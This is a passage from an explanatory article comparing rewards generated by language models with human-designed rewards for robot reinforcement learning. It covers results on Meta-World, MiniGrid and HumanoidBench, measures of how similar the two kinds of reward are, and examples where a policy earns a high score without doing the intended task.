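pouring = 0.5 − 2 × (kettle spout to bucket handle)
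```

Each of the first two lines adds up five distances, one per finger. The reward uses sensible variables (the hands, the handles and the spout), but its last term, for pouring, is positive only if the spout is within 0.25 of the bucket's handle. Suppose the right hand already holds the kettle, with the spout 0.4 away. When the left hand moves in and its sum falls from 0.71 to 0.69, the agent gains 0.02 for getting closer but loses 0.3 because the pouring term switches on at −0.3. The agent therefore scores higher by keeping its left hand just outside the distance at which that term switches on.

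The training records fit this explanation. After the first checkpoint, the left hand's average sum stayed between 0.69 and 1.02. The pouring term can reach 0.5, but its average was at most 0.04 at every checkpoint. A different limit or a bonus that starts at zero might have fixed the reward. An engineer could have found the fault from the same records, so the example shows how much a published human reward can be improved, but it provides little evidence about whether a person could have made the improvement.

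It also fits Ma and colleagues' guess that designers are better at choosing variables than at using them. If that is generally true, it makes sense for a person to write a draft and the search to revise it. But the evidence comes from a handful of tasks in one benchmark, and specialists wrote the drafts. A beginner's draft might include the wrong variables and misdirect the search.

### Smaller searches against experts

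Sun and colleagues compared CARD with expert-designed rewards on six tasks from Meta-World and six from ManiSkill2. CARD wrote one reward and revised it twice, far fewer than Eureka's 400 attempts, so a good result is harder to attribute to picking the best of many candidates.

According to the abstract, CARD beat the expert reward on three of the 12 tasks and did about as well on seven, which implies that it did worse on the other two. The results section also reports three wins but describes CARD as comparable on all the remaining tasks. The paper shows the results as learning curves averaged over five training runs and doesn't define "comparable", so the two statements may rest on different readings of the same curves. Either way, CARD mostly matches the expert rewards and occasionally beats them, which would still be useful if it saves an engineer's time.

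The result depends partly on when CARD stops revising the reward. A third revision helped on some difficult tasks, including unlocking a door, but performance fell considerably on two others, pressing a handle from the side and turning a tap. Sun and colleagues suspect that the model makes good rewards worse by revising them. A system that always uses the latest revision needs a good rule for when to stop. Eureka avoids this problem by returning the best reward it has found.

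Sun and colleagues took their tasks and learner settings from Text2Reward. They also ran it as a baseline, once with reward code that people had helped to improve and once with code generated without human feedback. CARD matched or beat both versions on every task. When Sun and colleagues generated Text2Reward's programs themselves, 48% failed to run, compared with 12% for CARD. The version with human feedback isn't purely automatic, so if it beat an expert reward, part of the credit would belong to the people who gave the feedback. Text2Reward also has a variant that shows the model an expert-written reward from a related task, according to *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*.

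The same preprint describes two methods that are even harder to compare with human rewards. One is DrEureka, which extends Eureka to physical robots. Its prompt includes instructions to produce stable, smooth motion. After the reward search, the language model decides how to vary friction, mass and similar quantities during training, so that the policy can cope with differences between the simulator and reality. People then try the resulting policies on the real robot. If one of these policies beats one that engineers trained, the cause may be the reward, the variation, or the choice among policies on the robot. Testing the reward alone would require training policies on both rewards with the same variation.

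The other method writes rewards for a car in the racing game *Gran Turismo*. Its search uses no fitness score. One model describes pairs of video clips, another picks the better driver in each pair, and a person comments on the overall winner. The method therefore lacks Eureka's advantage of searching with the same score later used to evaluate its rewards. But a person's comments guide the search, so a fair comparison would give human designers as many rounds of watching and revising.

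### Tasks where the human reward wins

*When LLM Reward Design Fails* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) compares generated and human rewards on 13 tasks. Nine are from MiniGrid, a set of grid worlds where an agent may have to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. The other four involve simulated robots. People tuned the sizes of the bonuses in the human rewards. A small language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, wrote the generated rewards, either in a single attempt or with up to three rounds of short training runs and revisions.

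These are the results for eight of the tasks. The first six rows show success rates, and the last two show average returns:

| Task | Environment's own reward | Single attempt | With revisions | Human reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LavaGap | 64.4% | 38.2% | 54.4% | 63.1% |
| DoorKey 8 × 8 | 2.3% | 58.3% | 97.6% | 100.0% |
| UnlockPickup | 0.1% | 15.8% | 24.3% | 18.9% |
| KeyCorridor | 11.7% | 31.2% | 86.7% | 29.2% |
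| FourRooms | 27.2% | 19.9% | 23.3% | 17.7% |
| Reacher (robot arm) | 65.0% | 77.0% | 73.7% | 75.4% |
| HalfCheetah (runner) | 1,864 | 2,190 | 2,215 | 2,287 |
| Hopper (one leg) | 453 | 485 | 472 | 462 |

Across all 13 tasks, the revised rewards had the higher average on seven and the human rewards on six. Rewards generated in a single attempt beat the human ones on six tasks and lost on seven. Many of these differences are tiny, and Wang and colleagues say they don't claim a general advantage for generated rewards. The only large win for generated rewards was on KeyCorridor. In FourRooms, the agent did worse with any added reward than with the environment's sparse reward alone, and it did worst with the human one.

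Wang and colleagues also looked at how the generated rewards fail. One reward for DoorKey gave 0.02 for every step forward. The agent learned to walk in circles and reached the goal about 5% of the time. Fifty steps forward earn 1 point, the most MiniGrid gives for reaching the goal. This is the same mistake as rewarding the arm for hovering next to the cube, and Wang and colleagues call it *reward flooding*. Other programs used the wrong numbers for the agent's actions or read variables that the environment doesn't have. These errors disappeared when the prompt described the interface completely.

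A search can also damage a reward that works. The system warned the language model of reward hacking, in which the agent collects reward without doing the task, whenever the average reward was high and the success rate was low. HalfCheetah and Hopper have no yes-or-no definition of success, so their success rate was always zero and the warning appeared in every round. The model then removed terms that had helped. Wang and colleagues replaced the warning for these two tasks, and the table shows results with the new one. The new warning stopped the false alarms, but the results were not clearly better than those from a single attempt.

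On Hopper, the time spent searching might have been better used for training. With the environment's own dense, human-designed reward, training for 1,600 episodes, the total used by the original version of the search, gave an average return of 882, compared with 525 for the search. This comparison equalises training episodes and leaves out tuning effort, but it is a reason to be cautious about comparisons in which only the automatic method gets the extra episodes.

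### One reward or the average reward?

Wang and colleagues' results look much less favourable to language models than Ma and colleagues' do, partly because the two groups summarise their results differently. Ma and colleagues report the best of five searches, whereas Wang and colleagues had the model write a new reward for each of ten runs and averaged all ten, including the failures. The human reward is the same program in every run, so its average is not affected by variation in the reward.

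On DoorKey, nearly all the variation in success rate comes from which reward is generated. When Wang and colleagues trained ten policies under one generated reward, the success rates had a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points. When they trained one policy under each of ten generated rewards, it was 47.5 points, because a reward there either works or doesn't.

The single-attempt average of 58.3% therefore means roughly that about 58% of the generated rewards work. In that case, the chance that at least one of several independent attempts works is:

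```
3 attempts      1 − 0.417³ = 93%
5 attempts      1 − 0.417⁵ = 99%
```

Wang and colleagues tried the first of these. They generated three rewards, trained a policy briefly on each, then trained fully with the best one and got an average success rate of 92.3%. The human reward, at 100%, would look far better than the average of single attempts, but probably about equal to the best of five. The average measures what a user gets from one request to the model, and the best of five measures what the model can deliver when someone tests all five attempts.

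Generated rewards are less likely to fail when a better model writes them. In another experiment, Wang and colleagues gave three models a fuller prompt. Claude Opus 5's first attempts averaged 91.1% on DoorKey and 84.2% on KeyCorridor, and its revised rewards reached 99.9% on both. The human rewards in the main experiment reached 100% on DoorKey and 29.2% on KeyCorridor. With the same fuller prompt, Haiku's revised rewards reached only 46.5% on KeyCorridor, far below the 86.7% in the table, which suggests that the earlier result was unstable. After correction for multiple comparisons, none of the differences between first attempts and revisions was statistically significant.

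### Could the model know the answer?

Eureka's benchmarks were probably too recent for GPT-4 to have seen their code. But Ma and colleagues acknowledge that researchers had already used many of the Isaac Gym tasks in other simulators for years. The MuJoCo humanoid task dates from 2016, so GPT-4 may well have seen its reward function.

Newer models may also have been trained on the benchmark's code, a possibility that *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* lists among its limitations. If so, leaving the benchmark's reward out of the prompt doesn't prevent a model from reproducing what it learned of that reward in training.

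MiniGrid is a somewhat cleaner test because its rewards are sparse, so its code contains no dense reward to copy. Opus 5's good results there suggest that it doesn't need to copy one. But people have written many shaped rewards for such puzzles, and some are probably online. A more convincing test would use new tasks, or old ones with altered goals and renamed variables, and check whether the lead over human rewards persists.

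### How similar are the two kinds of reward?

If language models mostly reproduced human-designed rewards, their programs should resemble them. Two studies measured this and seem to disagree.

Ma and colleagues trained policies with Eureka's rewards on the Isaac Gym tasks and measured how closely Eureka's reward and the human reward were correlated across all the training steps. Most Eureka rewards were only weakly correlated with the human ones but outperformed them. The correlation was lower on harder tasks, and for a few rewards it was negative. They conclude that Eureka can discover new principles of reward design that may go against human intuition.

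One of the printed examples, a reward for turning an object in a robot hand, trained better policies than the human reward even though part of it looks more like a mistake than a principle. It had a correlation of −0.26 and a normalized score of 1.45. Its orientation term compares the object with the target using quaternions, which can represent every orientation in two ways with opposite signs. When the object is in the correct orientation, the term gives 1.65 if the signs are opposite and 1 if they agree. It also gives 1 when the object is half a turn away from the target.

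The cabinet reward that scored 11.98 had a correlation of −0.30. One of its three terms is exp(20 × opening), which is 1 when the drawer is closed and about 2,400 at an opening of 0.39, where the task counts as solved. Neither of the other two terms exceeds 1. Eureka's advice to the model is to rescale a term that is much larger than the rest, and a careful engineer would probably have done so.

This example also shows a weakness of plain correlation. A reward of exp(20 × opening) and a reward equal to the opening both increase as the drawer opens further. But if the recorded openings are spread evenly between 0 and 0.39, the correlation between the two rewards is only about 0.76, because the first reward is much larger at the few steps where the drawer is wide open than at all the others.

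EPIC, the measure that BIRD's researchers used, first removes potential-based shaping from both rewards. It then turns the correlation ρ between the cleaned rewards into a distance:

```
distance = √( (1 − ρ) / 2 )
```

Identical rewards have a distance of 0, unrelated ones about 0.71 and opposite ones 1. On Meta-World, Eureka's rewards had an average distance of about 0.2 from the human ones, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.92. Random rewards had a distance of 0.65, or a correlation of about 0.16. On four MuJoCo tasks, the generated rewards were further from the human ones, at 0.3 to 0.45, compared with 0.74 for random rewards. The *Gran Turismo* method, which never sees the benchmark's score, had a distance of about 0.3 on Meta-World. A copied reward would have a distance of 0, so the models didn't simply reproduce the human rewards, although they could have roughly memorized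 them.

Removing the shaping can make an enormous difference. Suppose that an arm approaches the cube in three steps, waits for one step and then lifts it. One reward pays only for the lift. The other adds potential-based shaping, without discounting, with a potential that rises by 0.6 on each step of the approach and is zero at the end:

```
step              1      2      3      4      5     total
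lift only        0.0    0.0    0.0    0.0    1.0     1.0
with shaping     0.6    0.6    0.6    0.0   −0.8     1.0
```

The correlation between the two rows is −0.91, but the rewards differ only by shaping, so they have the same optimal policies and their EPIC distance is zero. Some of Eureka's apparent novelty may also be only a difference in shaping, where the generated reward gives credit for progress on different steps from the human one.

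The two studies also looked at different behaviour. Ma and colleagues included everything the agent did during training, starting with its first random movements. The BIRD researchers compared rewards on 1,024 steps taken from policies that already perform the task well. Two rewards could give similar scores to a skilled arm that reaches, grips and lifts, but different scores to failed attempts. The models differed as well, and so did the tasks. Meta-World's tasks are simpler than turning an object in a robot hand, and Ma and colleagues found the highest similarity on simple tasks. Neither paper applied both measures to the same rewards, so it isn't clear which difference matters most.

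Neither study suggests that resembling the human reward makes a reward better. In BIRD, the correlation between a reward's distance from the human one and its rank was close to zero on both MuJoCo and Meta-World, though correlations on individual tasks were as strong as 0.4, positive or negative. This may be because nearly all the generated rewards were fairly close to the human one, so their distances varied little. It may also be because the comparison uses only skilled behaviour, while much of a reward's purpose is to guide an agent that has no skill yet. Screening candidates by their closeness to an existing human reward would rule out the random ones, but would give a designer little idea which of the rest to train.

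## When a high score is not the intended behaviour

Most of the comparisons so far rank policies by a score. But the arm that flicks the cube into the air gets a perfect score from a fitness that only checks the cube's height. A policy can be good by at least three standards:

- Score: the number the benchmark gives the policy.
- Completion: whether the policy does the task, as a person would understand it.
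- Naturalness: whether it does the task in the way the designer wanted. An arm that holds the cube up but jerks violently completes the task unnaturally.

The terms "completion" and "naturalness" come from *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, which includes a study of how people rate policies on both.

### Reward hacking

The arm that hovers next to the cube and the DoorKey agent that walks in circles are both examples of *reward hacking*, which means earning a high reward without doing what the designer intended. Both score low on fitness, because the arm never lifts the cube and the agent rarely reaches the goal. A search that trains policies under the rewards that produced this behaviour will therefore discard those rewards.

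A fault in the fitness is worse, because the search then selects for it. If flicking the cube counts as success, the search will prefer a reward that teaches flicking and succeeds 90% of the time to one that teaches gripping and succeeds 85% of the time. A longer search is also more likely to run into the fault. Suppose that 2% of candidate rewards train a policy that exploits it, and that the candidates are independent. The chance of testing at least one such reward is then:

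```
4 candidates        1 − 0.98⁴    =  8%
40 candidates       1 − 0.98⁴⁰   = 55%
400 candidates      1 − 0.98⁴⁰⁰  = 99.97%
```

An engineer who tries four rewards will probably never find the fault, but a search with 400 candidates almost certainly will. If the exploit scores higher than the intended behaviour, the search will return it.

Some researchers use scores that can be high even when the robot doesn't do what was intended. For example, BIRD counts a Meta-World episode as a success if the benchmark's success flag is on for at least one of the 500 steps, so an arm that gets an object to its goal and then immediately knocks it away would pass.

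### Two raters and 257 clips

Two of the BIRD researchers watched 257 clips of trained policies to see how well scores match human judgement. They rated completion on a five-point scale and also rated naturalness for 214 of the clips. They knew the purpose of the study but not which method had produced each clip.

The table compares their completion ratings with the benchmark scores, both rescaled from 0 to 1. The rank correlation is 1 if the clips are in the same order by rating and by score, and 0 if the two orders are unrelated.

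| Benchmark | Clips | Average score | Average human rating | Rank correlation (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-World | 79 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.78 (0.60 to 0.89) |
| MuJoCo | 41 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.57 (0.38 to 0.72) |
| Assistax | 70 | 0.24 | 0.45 | 0.36 (0.00 to 0.76) |
| HumanoidBench | 67 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.26 (0.04 to 0.47) |

On Meta-World, a viewer can easily see whether a drawer is open, and the scores and ratings mostly agree. The generous success flag doesn't seem to do much harm there.

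The score correlates poorly with human ratings on Assistax and HumanoidBench, for different reasons. On Assistax, the ratings were more favourable than the scores. The robot reaches the person and holds a plausible pose, but the camera is often too far away to show whether the tool touches its target, so the raters were probably wrong. On HumanoidBench, the scores were more favourable than the ratings, because the score rewards upright forward movement that the raters didn't accept as walking or crawling. Nearly all the human ratings there were also close to the bottom of the scale, which left little variation for the score to correlate with.

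The raters agreed more about completion than about naturalness. Their ratings had a correlation of 0.83 for completion (24 clips rated by both) and 0.54 for naturalness (17 clips). HumanoidBench was the exception, since 70 of its 73 naturalness ratings were the lowest possible, and the raters gave all 73 with high confidence. People may find it easier to agree that a movement is wrong than to agree on what the right one looks like.

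Of the 75 clips with high completion ratings, 11 (15%) had low naturalness ratings. The researchers picked clips to cover a range of scores, so the share could be higher or lower among the policies that searches return. The ratings came from two of the preprint's authors, a very small and unusual sample of people, but two raters are enough to recognise an obvious failure such as a robot flailing instead of walking.

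### A painful scratch and a backward walk

One Assistax task is to scratch a person's itching arm. A policy from one of the searches earned at least 75% of the available human-designed reward, but at one point it pressed on the simulated arm with over 3 kilonewtons of force, roughly the weight of 300 kg. The BIRD researchers note that this would cause severe pain.

The human-designed reward for this task includes a term for contact force, but the reward is summed over 1,000 steps, so a single terrible step hardly changes the total. BIRD's score for Assistax has the same weakness. It is a share of steps, so one step with a crushing force would lower it by at most 0.1 percentage points. The person being scratched would care much more about the worst step than about the average.

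HumanoidBench's reward for walking multiplies scores for standing upright, moving at close to 1 metre per second, and using little effort. Of 67 learned policies on the walking and crawling tasks, nine earned more than 75% of the human-designed reward, and raters judged all nine unnatural.

To rule out the possibility that the strange movements were just an accident of the learning algorithm, the BIRD researchers scripted two policies without any learning. In one, the humanoid hops along facing backwards. In the other, it rocks in place. Both received about as much human-designed reward as the learned policies. As the preprint describes it, the walking reward doesn't depend on which way the robot faces or whether its legs take turns. It is less clear why rocking in place scores well, since the reward depends on speed. Perhaps the reward for the forward half of each rock is larger than the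 penalty for the backward half.

The scripted policies show that the human-written reward is faulty. This also matters for automated search, because BIRD's supervised methods rank their candidates on HumanoidBench by the return under this reward. The search might therefore discard a language model's excellent reward for walking in favour of one that teaches hopping.

### Rating the video with a model

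Lee and colleagues built RDA to catch such problems without a person watching. Their version of the reward design problem replaces the fitness with a measure of how well the policy's behaviour matches an instruction. RDA estimates this match with a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input.

RDA's rewards have one term for each subtask of the instruction. RDA records three attempts by every policy it trains and gives the model 20 frames from each attempt, along with the values of the reward terms. The model describes what the robot does in each subtask and scores it 0, 0.5 or 1. It then revises the best reward and, if necessary, the wording of a subtask.

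In one example, a humanoid has to walk up to a box, stand behind it and push it to a target. An early policy delivered the box every time, but it did so by leaning its torso against the box. A search that looked only at the success rate would have had nothing left to improve. The vision-language model gave the subtask of placing both hands on the box half marks and rewrote it to require two flat palms. It also changed the reward, so that the term for moving the box forward is now multiplied by:

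```
min(left-hand score, right-hand score)
```

Pushing the box earns almost nothing if either hand is out of place. Over the following rounds, the rating for following the instruction rose from 0.30 to 0.68. Eureka's policies got 0.28, and its humanoid threw the box.

The new reward also has a loophole, because the hand score in the printed code depends on how close the hand is to the centre of the box's rear face, not on whether it touches the box. A hand hovering 5 cm behind the centre scores 0.77, while a palm flat on the box but 20 cm to one side scores only 0.36. A humanoid could therefore still collect much of this reward by keeping its hands near the box and pushing with another part of its body. RDA would have to detect this on video and revise the reward again.

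Lee and colleagues compared RDA with Eureka and with the benchmarks' human-designed rewards on 12 tabletop tasks from ManiSkill and four whole-body tasks from HumanoidBench. Both automated methods used GPT-5 and the same amount of training:

| Reward | ManiSkill: success | ManiSkill: follows instruction | HumanoidBench: success | HumanoidBench: follows instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RDA | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.42 | 0.70 |
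| Eureka | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.52 | 0.47 |
| Human-designed | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.05 | 0.16 |

(The paper's text gives 0.08 and 0.25 for the human-designed rewards on HumanoidBench, but the results for the individual tasks average 0.05 and 0.16.)

On the short tabletop tasks, Eureka and RDA did about equally well. On the longer tasks, RDA followed instructions better than Eureka but succeeded less often. Eureka selects rewards by success and RDA selects them by a model's ratings, so each method did best on the measure closest to the one it selects by. This is expected if both searches work, but it also means that the ratings can't be used to decide which policies are better.

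GPT-4.1, not people, rated how well the policies followed instructions. To reduce bias, Lee and colleagues chose a different model from the one that guided the search. GPT-4.1's ratings are hard to accept on at least one task, in which the humanoid has to catch a basketball and throw it into the basket. RDA's policies never scored a basket, yet it gave them a perfect 1.00 for following the instruction. Without this task, RDA's average rating on HumanoidBench falls to 0.60 and Eureka's to 0.46, which cuts RDA's lead from 0.23 to 0.14.

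A separate test supports the idea that the video helps. On two tasks, inserting a charger and pushing the box, the researchers added RDA's parts to Eureka one at a time. Starting each policy from the previous best one made little difference. Adding video analysis raised instruction-following from 0.35 to 0.82 and success from 0.55 to 0.83. The rise in success is more convincing because the simulator measures it, without relying on a model's judgement.

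### How far the judge can be trusted

BIRD compares completion ratings from people and from a model, Claude Opus 5, with the benchmark scores. The human ratings were off by about 0.23 on average, whether the policy scored low, medium or high. The model was as accurate as people on low-scoring policies and slightly more accurate on medium ones, but its average error on high-scoring policies was about 0.42.

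A search guided by such a judge could therefore stall. In the early rounds, the judge has to distinguish a robot that falls over from one that reaches the box, which it does well. Later it has to distinguish a good policy from a very good one, and an error of 0.42 could easily be larger than the difference between them.

This number has two limitations as a measure of the judge. First, the error is the distance from the benchmark score, so a judge that correctly gives a low rating to a flailing humanoid with a high benchmark score looks inaccurate. Human raters face the same penalty, though, and their error didn't grow. Second, a search only needs the judge to rank policies correctly. If the judge rated every good policy 0.42 too low, it would still pick the best one. The preprint reports the size of the errors but not whether the judge ranks the good policies correctly.

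The judge's ratings are clearly useful, since ERA-U came second in BIRD's ranking without access to benchmark scores. They are probably least useful where the outcome is hard to see. RDA's results in BIRD were less consistent on Assistax and HumanoidBench, and the researchers suspect this is because video alone doesn't show things like contact force. They recommend also giving the judge relevant measurements, such as the robot's speed if the task is about speed.

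### Asking people

A reward search can also use human feedback to find behaviour that people want. Ma and colleagues let Eureka revise rewards in response to a person's written comments, and tested the results on a running humanoid, with 20 people giving their preferences. They conclude that text feedback alone can make the rewards progressively more human-aligned. The test was small and covered only one behaviour, but running was a good choice because a benchmark that scores a runner by its speed doesn't measure how the running looks.

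REvolve relies more heavily on human judgement. According to *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, it targets tasks such as driving, where good behaviour is hard to quantify. Its fitness scores come from people's choices between videos, so the search has no formula to exploit.

People can guard a fitness function only against exploits they can see. A panel watching the scratching robot on video might well have approved of it, because the force it applied would not be visible.

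### When the manner is the task

Some tasks require a robot to move in a particular way. A four-legged robot that has to trot, for example, should move diagonally opposite legs together, but a reward for forward speed might teach it to pull itself along with its front legs while its hind legs drag. In *ROOT*, Sadikoglu, Taparia and colleagues (2026) tested a search designed for such tasks.

Like RF-Agent, ROOT keeps every reward it has tried in a tree. It also keeps the trained policy and a model's notes on the video. Before each revision, one language model proposes a change, another criticises the proposal and a third decides. The search can return to an earlier reward if later revisions make the movement worse.

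People compared ROOT's policies with those of five other methods on three behaviours: a simulated ant crawling sideways like a crab, the same ant creeping like a spider, and a robot dog cantering. Excluding ties, they preferred ROOT's policies in 51% to 63% of comparisons, depending on the behaviour. The 51% figure is practically a draw, and the paper doesn't state how many people took part, so the error margin is unknown. The percentages also pool all five competitors, so ROOT could have lost to the best of them.

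A panel of three models rated ROOT's policies on seven tasks at 4.14 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.56 for the strongest competitor. But these ratings can be badly wrong about movement. One competing method's trot was rated 3.94 but scored 0% on a measure computed from the simulator. That measure multiplies scores for survival, speed, foot contacts and smoothness, so a zero on any one of them makes the result zero. The fault may not have been in the leg movements, but a policy that scores zero on any of the four is hardly trotting well. Sadikoglu and colleagues themselves warn that model ratings can't establish correct coordination.

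The simulator's measure doesn't fully capture the intended behaviour either. For the sideways-crawling ant, the correct pattern of foot contacts is apparently only part of what makes a movement look like a crab's. Another method's policy matched that pattern 65% of the time and ROOT's only 48%, yet the models rated ROOT's policy much higher (4.44 against 2.72), and people preferred ROOT on this task overall.

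Sadikoglu and colleagues also ran the trotting policy on a physical robot dog, without further training. The robot kept the diagonal pattern, and its rhythm was more regular than with either the manufacturer's controller or a policy trained with a hand-engineered reward, though the manufacturer's controller moved the diagonal legs more nearly in unison. Seven or eight trials per controller is limited evidence, but it shows that a gait found by reward search can transfer from simulation to a real robot.

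### Would a better score solve the problem?

These are arguably all faults of particular scores, and writing better scores could fix much of the problem. Assistax also comes with a reward meant to reflect human preferences, and the scratching policy did poorly on it, so a search that used this reward would have ranked that policy lower. For its comparison of methods on HumanoidBench, BIRD measures average forward speed, which should be close to zero for a humanoid that rocks in place. Requiring the cube to stay up for two seconds would rule out flicking.

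The humanoid that hops backwards could still get a high average speed. Someone has to anticipate the next loophole, or find it by looking at policies, and then decide what the measure should count instead. This is the same kind of work as designing a reward, although it may be easier because a fitness measure doesn't have to guide an untrained agent. A detailed measure can also fail to capture the intended behaviour, as with the ant's foot contacts.

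There may be no single correct measure of naturalness, since the two raters agreed much less about it. A designer could still rule out behaviour that nearly everyone would reject. For instance, any policy that ever exceeds a safe force could get a fitness of zero, so that a brief violation isn't averaged out over 1,000 steps.

The BIRD researchers expect the gap between score and naturalness to widen as searches get stronger, unless the objective or the feedback includes naturalness. This is a hypothesis, since their study didn't compare the naturalness of results from weaker and stronger searches. It is consistent with how reward hacking works, though, because a search that tests more rewards has more chances to find a fault in the score.

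Checking the result takes less work than guiding the search. A standard BIRD search trains 40 policies but returns one reward, so a person only has to watch the policy trained with that reward. They would notice within seconds if a humanoid was hopping backwards, but they wouldn't know the force on the patient's arm unless somebody had measured it.
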